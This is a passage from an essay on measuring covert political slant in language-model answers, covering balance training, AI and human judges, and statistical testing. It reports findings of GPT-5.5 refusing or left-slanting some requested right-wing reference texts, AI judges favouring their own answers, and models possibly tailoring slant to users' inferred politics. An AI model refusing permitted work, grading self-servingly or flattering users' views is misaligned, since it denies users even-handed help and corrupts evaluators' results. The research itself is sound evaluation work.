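3. It also discourages landlords from maintaining their buildings.
4. Supporters claim that good design can limit these harms.
5. They say it may help some tenants stay in their homes.
6. They argue it could also slow displacement.
7. The right choice depends on local conditions.

The case against rent control (side B) now consists of sentences 2 and 3 (19 words), and the case for it (side A) consists of sentences 4 to 6 (27 words). For each feature, the score is positive when the answer favours side B and negative when it favours side A. For the first and last positions, +0.5 means that side B has the position and −0.5 means that side A does. We leave open whether coming first or last helps a side.

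If x is the result for "adopt" and y is the result for "reject", the average, (x + y)/2, measures how far the model leans towards side B whichever way we ask. Half the difference, (x − y)/2, measures how far it favours the side that answers "no".

| Feature | "Adopt" | "Reject" | Lean towards side B | Lean towards "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word index | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Comes first | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
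| Comes last | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Has an unanswered rebuttal | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hedge gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both answers, the model starts with the side that answers "yes", then gives the side that answers "no" more words and a reply that goes unanswered. This favours opponents of rent control in one answer and supporters in the other. But the model hedges every claim for rent control and no claim against it in both answers, so the wording of the question doesn't explain the hedging.

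An AI judge that simply looked for differences between the two answers would wrongly treat the change in order as slant and miss the hedging, which is the same in both. Slant shows up as a difference between the answers when the requests are for one-sided text, but in answers to a two-sided question it shows up in whatever stays the same. A model could even give two identical, heavily slanted answers and get a perfect score for consistency.

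A lean that persists when the wording changes may still be justified by the evidence. The San Francisco study found good evidence on both tenants and supply, so a hedge gap of 1 isn't justified here. Someone has to compare the claims with the evidence to know this, because the table alone doesn't show it.

A full test would need many policies, balanced between the political camps. With 100 policies, two wordings and ten repetitions, it would take 2,000 answers per model, as many as Phan and colleagues collect. The results should list each feature separately. If we added up the rows of the table, a lean in hedging could cancel out an opposite lean in the space given to each side, though a reader may notice only one of them.

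### Training a model towards balance

Once a company has a score, it can train a model to improve that score. Phan and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, using a method called Political Consistency Training. They started with about 1,000 entries from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model pick roughly 500 with a clear left–right divide. From these they made 500 requests for one-sided text, such as "Tell me how good" a policy is, and 500 open requests that ask "Tell me about" a topic.

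The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds that get higher rewards. An AI judge rates how helpful each answer to a one-sided request is, and the reward ranges from −4 for the least helpful to 2 for the most helpful.

The open requests are more relevant to hidden slant. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two reference texts, one with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant. A judge then places the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 (like the left text) to 5 (like the right text), where 3 is balanced. The judge also rates how helpful the answer is, and the reward is a balance score multiplied by a helpfulness score.

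| Judge's placement | Broken answer | Fence-sitting answer | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly slanted (1 or 5) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mildly slanted (2 or 4) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced (3) | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Multiplying stops the model from earning a high reward by hedging everything, as it could have if the researchers had rewarded only balance. But with these numbers, a helpful answer with a mild slant earns more than a balanced answer that hedges. If the model can't easily be both helpful and balanced on some topic, the training will push it towards the mild slant. Most users may prefer that, but it results from a choice about how to set the numbers.

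Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Both scores were higher than those of any of the much larger commercial models tested. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to judge the final results instead of the judge used in training, so the gains didn't simply come from fitting the model to the training judge's preferences. On Anthropic's pairs, even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent. Refusals disappeared, and the share of answers with opposing perspectives rose from 39 to 43 percent.

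A sentiment score of 61.5 percent still leaves plenty of room for improvement. On the same assumption about the three-point scale, it means the judge found some bias in 38.5 to 77 percent of pairs. Although half of the training used open requests, the benchmark uses only requests for one-sided text. Its scores therefore don't measure hidden slant in two-sided answers, which the training may well have reduced.

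Training the model to treat the sides evenly also changed what it chooses when it has to take a side, though the reward didn't target those choices. Phan and colleagues had the model pick between pairs of policies and placed it on a scale where simulated versions of Kamala Harris and Mitt Romney score −9.6 and 9.5. Training moved its score from −8.1 to −5.0, which is still on the left.

### Who decides where the middle is

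The judge treats the midpoint between the left and right reference texts as balanced, so the training can only be as fair as those texts. Suppose we could measure slant from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and the left text scored −4 and the right text 8. The midpoint would be 2, so the training would reward the model for leaning slightly right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model would learn to treat such an imbalance as "balanced".

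They checked reference texts from four models before choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI judge assessed whether each text had the intended slant and whether the two texts in a pair were clearly different. About 98 percent of Gemini's pairs were usable, compared with only 45 percent of GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5's left and right texts were often almost the same. In 1.9 percent of cases, GPT-5.5 also refused to write the right-wing text or slanted it to the left, mostly on topics involving race and identity. It never refused to write the left-wing text or slanted it to the right.

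This check would catch a model that won't play one of the roles, but it would miss our example of −4 and 8, because those two texts are clearly different and slant in the right directions. The judge didn't assess whether the texts are equally far from the middle, which is what matters. One could ask people from both camps to rate how slanted each text is, then discard the lopsided pairs. The researchers suggest having people write the texts, which might also help, though a skilled writer on one side could still shift the midpoint.

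The midpoint between two equally slanted texts can still be inaccurate. If the right-wing text denies a well-established fact and the left-wing text states it, an answer halfway between them is wrong. Phan and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving out purely scientific topics, and their list of techniques includes false balance. But political topics include many factual claims, and the reward has no separate term for whether they are true.

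### A system prompt that traded help for balance

Retraining a model is expensive, so developers also use system prompts. Anthropic uses one to tell Claude to provide balanced information and use neutral terms, an approach it describes as helpful but not foolproof. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the public version of this prompt.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
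|---|---|---|---|
| Without system prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The gain on one score almost exactly matches the loss on the other. With the system prompt, many answers went from fully helpful to partially helpful. Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone doesn't remove covert bias.

That seems too pessimistic, because the helpfulness score measures how much help Claude gives, not whether it helps both sides equally. If the system prompt made Claude add a paragraph of counterarguments to every essay, the score would fall even though both sides were still treated equally. Whether this is a loss depends on what the user wanted. Someone practising for a debate would find the extra paragraph annoying, but someone trying to make up their mind might be glad of it. Averaging the helpfulness and balance scores assumes that a point of each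 is worth the same, which readers need not accept.

Because of this trade-off, a company that reported only the sentiment score could make its model look fairer by making it less helpful. Claude 3 Opus scored 48.6 percent on sentiment, higher than any later Claude model that Phan and colleagues tested without a system prompt, but only 24.4 percent on helpfulness.

### Partisan structure behind balanced answers

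A model can also learn to write balanced text while keeping everything it needs to write partisan text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam looked for this inside Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the model before assistant training with the finished assistant.

Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the assistant's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic language. Any text the model processes gets a score along this direction, and positive scores are on the Republican side. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "The Vietnam War was" and "The best way to cook a steak is". The early version's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25. The assistant's scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, and it wrote a neutral answer to every political sentence.

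Tam found that the assistant's answers did not lean right, although its average score of 0.17 was on the Republican side. About two-thirds of that score was a constant that came from the tweets used to build the analysis. Most of the rest came from one model feature linked to formal writing with numbered points and citations, which Republicans happened to use more in those tweets, so this part largely reflected the assistant's style. A slant score based on a model's internal activity may therefore have little to do with politics, even if it has a partisan label.

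Tam also identified five patterns tied to political content, such as attacks on President Biden. None was active in the assistant on any of the 84 sentences, but the model could still represent them. Tam strengthened two of them in the experiment on diversity programmes, where only the early version became openly partisan. Tam concludes that training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it, and calls this functional rather than structural neutrality.

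The connection may have been weakened rather than cut, with only a large push having an effect. In earlier work that Tam describes, strengthening the whole partisan direction in the same assistant reversed its stance on some prompts. In the newer experiment, a push along the whole direction moved the partisan score about eight times as far as an equal push along either of the two political patterns. These results also come from one small model from 2024, and other companies train their models differently.

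By our definition, the hidden structure isn't slant, because a pattern that never affects the text doesn't change how anyone is treated. A model also needs information about partisan language to avoid using it, or to write a convincing case for either side on request. Removing that information could make its answers worse.

The best reason to care about the structure is that something might reactivate it. Tam suggests that this could happen in a long conversation if the model infers the user's politics. That is plausible, but Tam didn't test it here. If it did happen, the answers would change, so we could measure the effect in the answers.

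We also can't be sure that the 84 outputs were balanced. Tam judged them by whether they avoided a partisan stance and set out several perspectives, and our rent-control answer would pass that test too. We don't know which side came first or last in Tam's outputs, or which side's claims the model hedged.

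## Human and AI judges of slant

Tam judged whether the 84 outputs were balanced. Most benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but a developer could also ask the public. These judges can disagree about the same text, so we need to ask whether slant is a property of the text or depends on the reader.

Perceived slant is the lean that readers report. Some of it clearly comes from the text, as with the one-sided hedging in the rent-control answer, but it also depends on readers' own standards of balance.

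### What 10,007 Americans saw

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest study of perceived slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. Respondents compared answers head to head, making 18 assessments each and 180,126 in total, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

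A head-to-head comparison can show that one answer leans further left than another, but both could still lean the same way. Hall explains in the essay *AI's Political Architecture* that the researchers therefore also asked respondents whether an answer was slanted and in which direction. The zero point for this measure of slant is whatever the respondents consider neutral.

Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

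Those models and the ones in a second run, from late summer 2025, are now old. In the second run, Grok ranked as the most left-leaning of the major models, and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of five.

The agreement between the parties is the most convincing part of the study. If people simply resented answers that didn't flatter them, Democrats would have seen a lean to the right. But the study doesn't separate hidden slant from stated opinion. For example, when asked about the death penalty, one model from Alibaba argued for abolishing it and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, a lean that is obvious without a subtle measure.

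Telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and people rated the new answers as better. The new answers also contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Some were more even, such as one from a Google model that gave strong arguments on both sides, but readers may partly have responded to the vocabulary. A line such as "The right choice depends on local conditions" sounds neutral even when the rest of the answer is slanted. Adding only a line like that to slanted answers would show how much of the improvement comes from sounding balanced.

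### The same broadcast, opposite complaints

Partisans often disagree about which way a report is slanted. In the hostile media effect, people on both sides of a dispute see the same report as biased against them. In the original experiment, published in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Of these students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings.

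| Students' judgement | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Favourable references to Israel | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Unfavourable references to Israel | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Vallone and colleagues found two causes of the gap in perceived bias. First, the groups disagreed about what fair coverage would look like. Someone who thinks the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side will see an even report as unfair to that side, because they expect proportional treatment based on their own view of the evidence. Second, the groups seem to have perceived or remembered the content differently, since they disagreed about how many references were favourable. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this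 difference in perceived content, so both causes contributed.

The experiment didn't establish that the broadcasts were balanced, though people often describe them that way. The neutral students' average rating was also below 5. But only the less informed neutral students shared the pro-Israeli group's view, while the better informed ones gave ratings midway between the two partisan groups. Partisans who knew more complained more strongly, so recruiting raters who know a lot about housing policy could widen the disagreement about rent control.

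The effect isn't universal. In earlier pilot studies, supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan read articles about the 1980 election after it was over, and the researchers found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these readers still felt strongly about the election. A tenant facing eviction might well see hostility in our rent-control answer even if a typical survey respondent sees none.

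Changing a text can change how slanted readers think it is, though the changes one would expect to matter don't always do so. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, used a language model to replace emotive words in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal broadcaster, with milder synonyms. This had no effect on Republican readers' trust. In a second experiment the model changed the framing, and conservatives found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete. All six models that played the part of conservatives responded to the milder words, so simulated readers would have given the wrong result in the first experiment.

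### Who should be on the panel

A text's average rating depends heavily on who is on the panel. If we average all 144 Stanford students, the broadcasts score 3.9, a clear bias against Israel. If we leave out the neutral students and give the two partisan groups equal weight, the score rises to 4.8, which is nearly fair. With only partisans on the panel, the average would exceed 5 if more than 55 percent were pro-Arab students.

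We can write this as a formula. Let s be the lean towards side B that a reader with no stake would report. Supporters of side A see an extra lean of a towards side B, while supporters of side B see b less of it. If a share p of the panel supports side A and the rest support side B, the average rating is

s + pa − (1 − p)b.

With equal numbers from each camp, the average equals s only if a and b are the same. If a is 2 and b is 1, an answer with a true lean of 1 gets an average of 1.5.

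The panel can correct this error by also rating a mirror image of the answer, in which the two sides swap treatment. The mirror image has a true lean of −1, and the same panel rates it −0.5. Half the difference between the original answer's rating of 1.5 and this rating is 1, the original's true lean. This works only if the panel's error is the same for both texts and the second text is a true mirror image of the first. Order and hedges are easier to mirror than framing.

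A good panel therefore needs supporters and opponents of the policy itself. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still consist mostly of renters. Researchers should also report each camp's average separately, because an overall average of zero could mean that everyone found the answer fair or that the camps made opposite complaints. When both camps see a lean in the same direction, as in most of Westwood's comparisons, the panel's mix affects only the size of the measured lean.

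Raters shouldn't know which company's model wrote the answer, or hear anything about the model's politics before rating it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), both Democrats and Republicans who had been warned that ChatGPT was biased against their party were more likely to report such a bias after talking to it.

Even a well-chosen panel can't settle what is true. Hall accepts that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong. Perceived slant is most useful as a measure on questions of value, where experts have no better claim to decide than anyone else.

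### Readers can miss slant too

Readers may also fail to notice uneven treatment. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrite a news article about the US disaster agency FEMA in four ways. Each version was either neutral or emotional in tone, and either balanced or one-sided. Each group of 45 Americans read one version or the original, then rated it from 1 to 7.

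| Version | Perceived bias | Perceived imbalance of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Neutral and balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 |
| Emotional and balanced | 5.36 | 5.53 |
| Neutral and one-sided | 5.02 | 5.42 |
| Emotional and one-sided | 5.16 | 5.38 |

On average, readers rated the emotional, balanced version as the most biased. Khatiwada and colleagues link this to the hostile media effect and suggest that strong language makes the opposing view more noticeable. The evidence is thin because no difference between any two versions remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The averages also combine readers from all parties, so they can't show that each side saw bias against itself.

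The last column is more worrying for anyone who relies on human raters, because omitting the opposing view hardly changed how imbalanced the arguments seemed. Readers may not easily notice that arguments are missing if they have never seen them. Or the one-sided versions may not have been very one-sided. The researchers used software to label each sentence as for, neutral or against, then calculated the entropy of the labels, which measures how evenly the sentences are spread over the three categories. A text with only two of the three labels can't score above 1, but the one-sided versions scored 1.30 and 1.22, so either some opposing sentences remained or the software mislabelled others.

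Experts do better, but they also find direction difficult. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two specialists independently decided whether each answer was neutral and, if not, which way it leaned. Their agreement was 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65 on lean, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score for lean was just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67, so we shouldn't expect a judge that learns from these labels to be very precise about direction.

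### How an AI judge produces a score

Human panels are expensive, so most benchmarks use AI judges. The judge receives written instructions, the user's request and one or two answers, and returns a label or a number. Researchers average its scores over many answers. Some researchers take the score from the judge's written response. Anthropic instead used the probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned to the possible grades, so it had to choose how high a probability to require before a pair of answers passes.

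Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its scores with people's. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o rated the partisanship of news segments from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with human labels at 0.92 on 250 segments. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, the average rating from three AI judges correlated with human ratings at only 0.63 on 100 chatbot answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen those answers from the condition in which the judges agreed least.

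The spread of slant among the texts probably also matters. The television sample was chosen to cover a wide range from liberal to conservative, and extremes are easy to tell apart. Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.92 on such a sample and makes errors of the same typical size on every text. If the texts' true slants varied only a third as much, its correlation would fall to about 0.62. Hidden slant occupies a narrow part of the range, so a high correlation on partisan television is weak evidence that a judge can measure slant in two-sided answers.

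### Order, length and a model's own text

Older AI judges often preferred whichever answer came first. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no such position bias in any of its five general-purpose judges from 2026. Showing each pair of answers in both orders is still worthwhile, because smaller and more specialised judges continue to have this bias.

The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. The same study found that all five of its judges did. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges with a different method and found almost no such bias, though it cautions against generalising from one set of instructions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones.

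People, like AI judges, often prefer longer answers, sometimes for good reasons. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) therefore compares each judge's preference for length with that of human labellers, and most of its 12 judges favoured length more than people did. If a model's essay against rent control is padded, a judge with this bias may rate the model as helping opponents more than supporters.

A model's preference for its own text matters when a company uses that model to grade both its own products and its rivals'. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every one favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The size of the bias depended on the method of measurement. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher, but when it scored answers instead, it gave its own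 only 0.02 extra points. Ranking forces a choice between nearly equal answers, so a slight preference can move an answer a whole place.

*PRIMEAPE* also found a preference for related models. After the researchers subtracted the preferences of human labellers and unrelated judges, GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6. But *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found no overall self-preference in GPT-5.4 when it graded models' use of software tools. The medical rankings are probably the better guide for slant, because programs can check much of the tool use but can't determine which of two essays is fairer.

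A judge's own political errors are a more direct threat. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A judge that made this error would find a left-wing lean in a balanced answer. The models also correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2 percent of far-right content.

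*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, hides the countries' names from the judge in some of the answers to guard against bias in the judge. For rent control, we could replace "tenants" and "landlords" with "group 1" and "group 2". If the score changes, the judge was responding to who the groups are. That isn't always a fault, because a judge needs to know the topic to decide whether a hedge is justified.

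### Why two graders disagreed about Llama 4

Anthropic checked its own judge by having GPT-5 grade answers to a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders' even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4, so the company read those answers to find out why.

GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such an answer might say only that the issue is complex and that people disagree. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both sides got useful help but one essay had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. Claude failed both kinds of pairs. Part of the gap between the two graders may also be technical, because Anthropic couldn't get probabilities from GPT-5 and so couldn't match their confidence thresholds.

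Claude's reading is closer to what we need, since giving one side a polite non-answer and the other a full essay is uneven treatment. The check can't show that Claude was right, but Anthropic could show the disputed pairs to a panel with members from both camps. The disagreement shows that the instructions allowed two definitions of even-handedness, much as Han's three scoring methods gave quite different scores to the same answers.

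In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges at all, arguing that a biased model may not detect its own bias, that AI grades often differ from the public's, and that few people will trust a company that grades its own models. Using another company's model as the judge partly addresses these objections, but two models can make the same mistake. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a study of the specialised model Jev in which about 96 percent of the verdicts from general-purpose judges repeated Jev's most confident errors, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

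### Planting a known slant

A better test is to change an answer in a known direction and see whether the judge's score moves the same way. For example, we could change "helps" to "may help" in "Rent control helps some tenants stay in their homes, but it reduces the supply of rental housing". The new version is less favourable to rent control, so a judge that gives both versions the same score has missed the hedge. The original answer doesn't have to be balanced, because only the change in score matters.

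*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes the editing this requires, which means changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest as close to the original as possible. But the paper has the opposite purpose from ours, since it tests whether judges ignore features that shouldn't affect their verdict.

A full test needs both kinds of change. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the harmless kind in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*. They added typing errors and informal spelling to 3,822 answers about social stereotypes and asked four judges for new verdicts. Verdicts changed from neutral to biased far more often than the reverse, up to 120 times as often. At a realistic level of errors, GPT-5.4 changed about 2 percent of its verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B up to 12 percent. Chatbots seldom make typing errors, but the result shows that a judge can call an answer biased because of a change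 that doesn't affect its meaning.

The closest published test of planted political slant is *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), which had models write articles with an intended ideological bias. Human annotators identified the bias 75 percent of the time. The study also asked models to pick the most neutral text from a set of biased alternatives. Phan and colleagues ran a similar check on their slanted reference texts. In both cases the slant runs through the whole text, so a correct verdict doesn't show whether the judge would notice a single hedge or a missing reply. Nobody seems to have published a test that plants these one at a time in two-sided answers.

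Such a test would also let researchers correct a judge's results. Suppose a judge flags 80 percent of answers with a planted hedge and 20 percent of those without one. If it then flags 38 percent of a model's ordinary answers, the true share is

(0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30.

As with stance labels, the researchers should do this separately for each side, in case the judge misses more of the hedges that weaken one side than of those that weaken the other. The correction also assumes that natural hedges are as easy to spot as planted ones, so it may overestimate how many the judge catches.

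### Checking scores without a judge

Some features of a text can be counted to check the judge. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) did this in *Silent Arbitration*, a study of conflicting instructions. They told five small and medium-sized models to play two opposing roles at once, such as a buyer and a seller or a conservative and a progressive, without saying which should prevail. An AI judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, labelled the form of each answer and separately placed the answer on a scale from −2 (fully the first role) to 2 (fully the second).

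The judge labelled 4,348 answers as compromises, but it placed 35 percent of them away from the midpoint.

| Pair of roles | Compromises | At the midpoint | Direction of most of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | 136 | 30% | Buyer (62%) |
| Statistical and plain language | 954 | 53% | Plain language (45%) |
| Conservative and progressive | 493 | 76% | Progressive (21%) |

An answer that looks like a compromise can therefore still favour one side, but the share that do is uncertain. When a second judge, GLM-5.2, scored the answers, 54 percent of those it called compromises were away from the midpoint. Our rent-control answer would probably be labelled "separation" instead, because it presents two views without merging them. Judges disagreed about that label in particular. On a sample of 120 answers, one judge applied it to 47 percent, while the other four each applied it to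 between 18 and 24 percent.

Lee and colleagues used numerical measures for two of the eight pairs of roles. They divided the buyer's or seller's counter-offer by the asking price, and counted digits in the answers meant to combine statistics with plain language. When Gemini Flash-Lite played only the statistical role, it used 18.2 digits per 100 words, compared with 0.6 in the plain role. Answers that combined the roles contained far fewer digits than the purely statistical ones. The researchers take this as support for the judge's finding that the combined answers lean towards plain language.

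That support is weaker than it sounds, because a fair compromise would also contain fewer digits than a purely statistical answer. The digit count shows a lean only if it falls below the halfway point, which is 9.4 for Gemini Flash-Lite. In the price negotiations, models playing the seller often repeated the asking price, and GPT-4o mini always did, so those cases had no counter-offer to compare. The political roles had no such check.

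Researchers can count more things in two-sided answers. For each answer, they can record the number of words on each side, the hedge gap and which side has an unanswered rebuttal, then compare these with the judge's score. If the judge calls our rent-control answer balanced despite a hedge gap of 1, someone should read the answer and the judge's reasons. If the judge's scores closely follow word counts even when the extra words are padding, it probably has a length bias. A disagreement can also reveal slant that the counts miss, such as the slant in the frame of the rewritten answer.

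## Telling systematic slant from chance and from tailoring to the user

Side B comes last in our rent-control answer, but that could be chance, since one side has to come last and another run might have ended with side A. The model might also have put side B last because information saved from earlier conversations identified the user as a landlord. We have to rule out chance before calling a lean systematic, and we have to vary who is asking to find out whether everyone gets the same lean.

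### Why we count topics, not answers

A systematic lean should show up across many disputes. From here on, side A is the position the left tends to favour on each topic, and side B is the one the right tends to favour. We ask about each topic several times, in both the original and the reversed wording, and average the results into one score per topic.

We average the answers within each topic because answers on the same topic resemble each other. Suppose side B speaks last on 23 of 40 topics, and all ten answers on a topic always agree. If we count topics, an even-handed model would produce a split at least this uneven 43 percent of the time. If we count the 400 answers as if they were independent, the split becomes 230 to 170 and the chance appears to be only 0.3 percent, but only because we have counted each topic ten times.

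Treating related questions as independent can greatly understate the chance error in a test's results. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average. Rewording a question doesn't create a new independent unit either. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) writes most questions in six versions but counts all versions of a question as one unit. By the same logic, OpenAI's test of about 500 questions has at most 100 independent units, because it asks five questions on each topic.

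Repeated runs still help, up to a point. Miller's formula for the variance of an average score (the square of its standard error) is

(V + W/K) / n,

where n is the number of topics, K is the number of runs per topic, V is how much the topics' true scores differ, and W is how much the runs on one topic differ. In one of Miller's illustrations, each question has a yes-or-no result and the chance of "yes" is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. If "yes" means that side B speaks last, the formula gives these standard errors.

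| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 topics, 1 run each | 40 | 0.079 |
| 40 topics, 5 runs each | 200 | 0.054 |
| 200 topics, 1 run each | 200 | 0.035 |

With 40 topics, even unlimited runs per topic would leave an error of 0.046. Adding topics is therefore more useful than repeating runs, but we need some repeats to measure how much the model's answers vary when nothing has changed.

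Miller advises against switching off the model's randomness. If side B comes last in 55 percent of ordinary answers on a topic, it might come last every time with the randomness off, which would make a slight tendency look like a fixed rule.

### A worked example with 40 topics

Suppose side B speaks last in most answers on 28 of the 40 topics and side A does on the other 12. We can use the sign test to calculate how often a model with no lean would produce a split at least this uneven. If each topic is equally likely to go either way, the chance of 28 or more for side B is about 0.0083. We would have been just as interested in 28 for side A, so we double this to get a two-sided p-value of about 0.017, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

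But we probably also tested which side comes first, which gets more words and which gets more hedges. With four independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, an even-handed model has a 19 percent chance of failing at least one. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The p-value of 0.017 is no longer significant, and side B would have needed 29 topics to meet the new threshold.

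Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next smallest with 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. If the hedge gap had a p-value of 0.001, our result would be the second smallest, with a threshold of 0.0167. Its unrounded p-value is 0.0166, so it would just pass. A result this close to the threshold needs another test, of that feature alone, on a new set of topics.

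The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers ran, not just the ones they would prefer to report. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, applies it this way. The p-value is also meaningless if researchers pick topics because they have already seen slanted answers on them.

A confidence interval is more informative than a pass/fail result. Side B's case comes last on 70 percent of our topics, with a 95 percent interval from about 55 to 82 percent. Subtracting one half gives a score of 0.20, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.32, so the lean could be trivial or very large. This interval is for one feature, and correcting for all four features would make it wider.

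A test of 40 topics can reliably detect only a large lean. At the corrected threshold, side B would have to come last on about 77 percent of all possible topics for us to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the lean. If the true share were 60 percent, we would miss it more than nine times in ten, and we would need roughly 280 topics for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. So a finding of "no significant slant" from 40 topics is only weak evidence that there is none. Kaplan recommends that anyone who reports no change also state how large a change the test could have missed, and anyone who reports no slant should do the same.

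Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that testing more topics doesn't reduce the error from choosing a particular AI judge. In Messing's tests on safety and ideology, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53 to 70 percent too small. Kaplan found instead that most of the noise came from the tested model. The two results are compatible, because Kaplan uses the same judge to compare a model before and after further training, so the judge's constant errors cancel. They don't cancel in an audit that reports how far one model leans, so such an audit should use several judges, or features such as word counts that don't need a judge.

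### Why an average of zero can hide slant

So far we have assumed that everyone gets similar answers. Suppose instead that a model leans towards whichever party the user supports. We give an answer a negative score if it favours the Democratic side and a positive score if it favours the Republican side, and we test each model with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users. The table compares this model with two others.

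| Imaginary model | Democrats' answers | Republicans' answers | Mean signed score | Mean absolute score | Mean lean towards own party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailors its answers | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leans right for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Varies at random | Half −0.5, half 0.5 | Half −0.5, half 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mean signed score shows whether the model favours one side overall. The mean absolute score ignores the sign and measures how far a typical answer is from balance. The last column reverses the sign for Democrats to show whether people get answers that suit their own party. A company that published only the signed score could truthfully report zero for the tailoring model, even though every user got a slanted answer.

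The absolute score has the opposite weakness, because it can't fall below zero and so random variation raises its average. Suppose a model has no lean on any topic, but its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, the mean absolute score of single answers will be about 0.4. Averaging four runs before taking the absolute value cuts this to about 0.2, even though the model hasn't changed.

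We therefore need to know how large the score would be by chance alone. One way to find out is to compare two sets of answers from the same model under the same conditions, which Kaplan calls a null test. To measure tailoring, we take the average gap between answers to different users and subtract the average gap between repeated answers to the same user, because only the excess can come from who is asking.

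### What ChatGPT told 160 voters

Researchers at Princeton University used this approach in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine) and ran the audit from October 31 to November 3, just before the midterm elections. Participants described their politics to the researchers, who didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT may have inferred some of it, because its memory feature draws on a user's earlier conversations.

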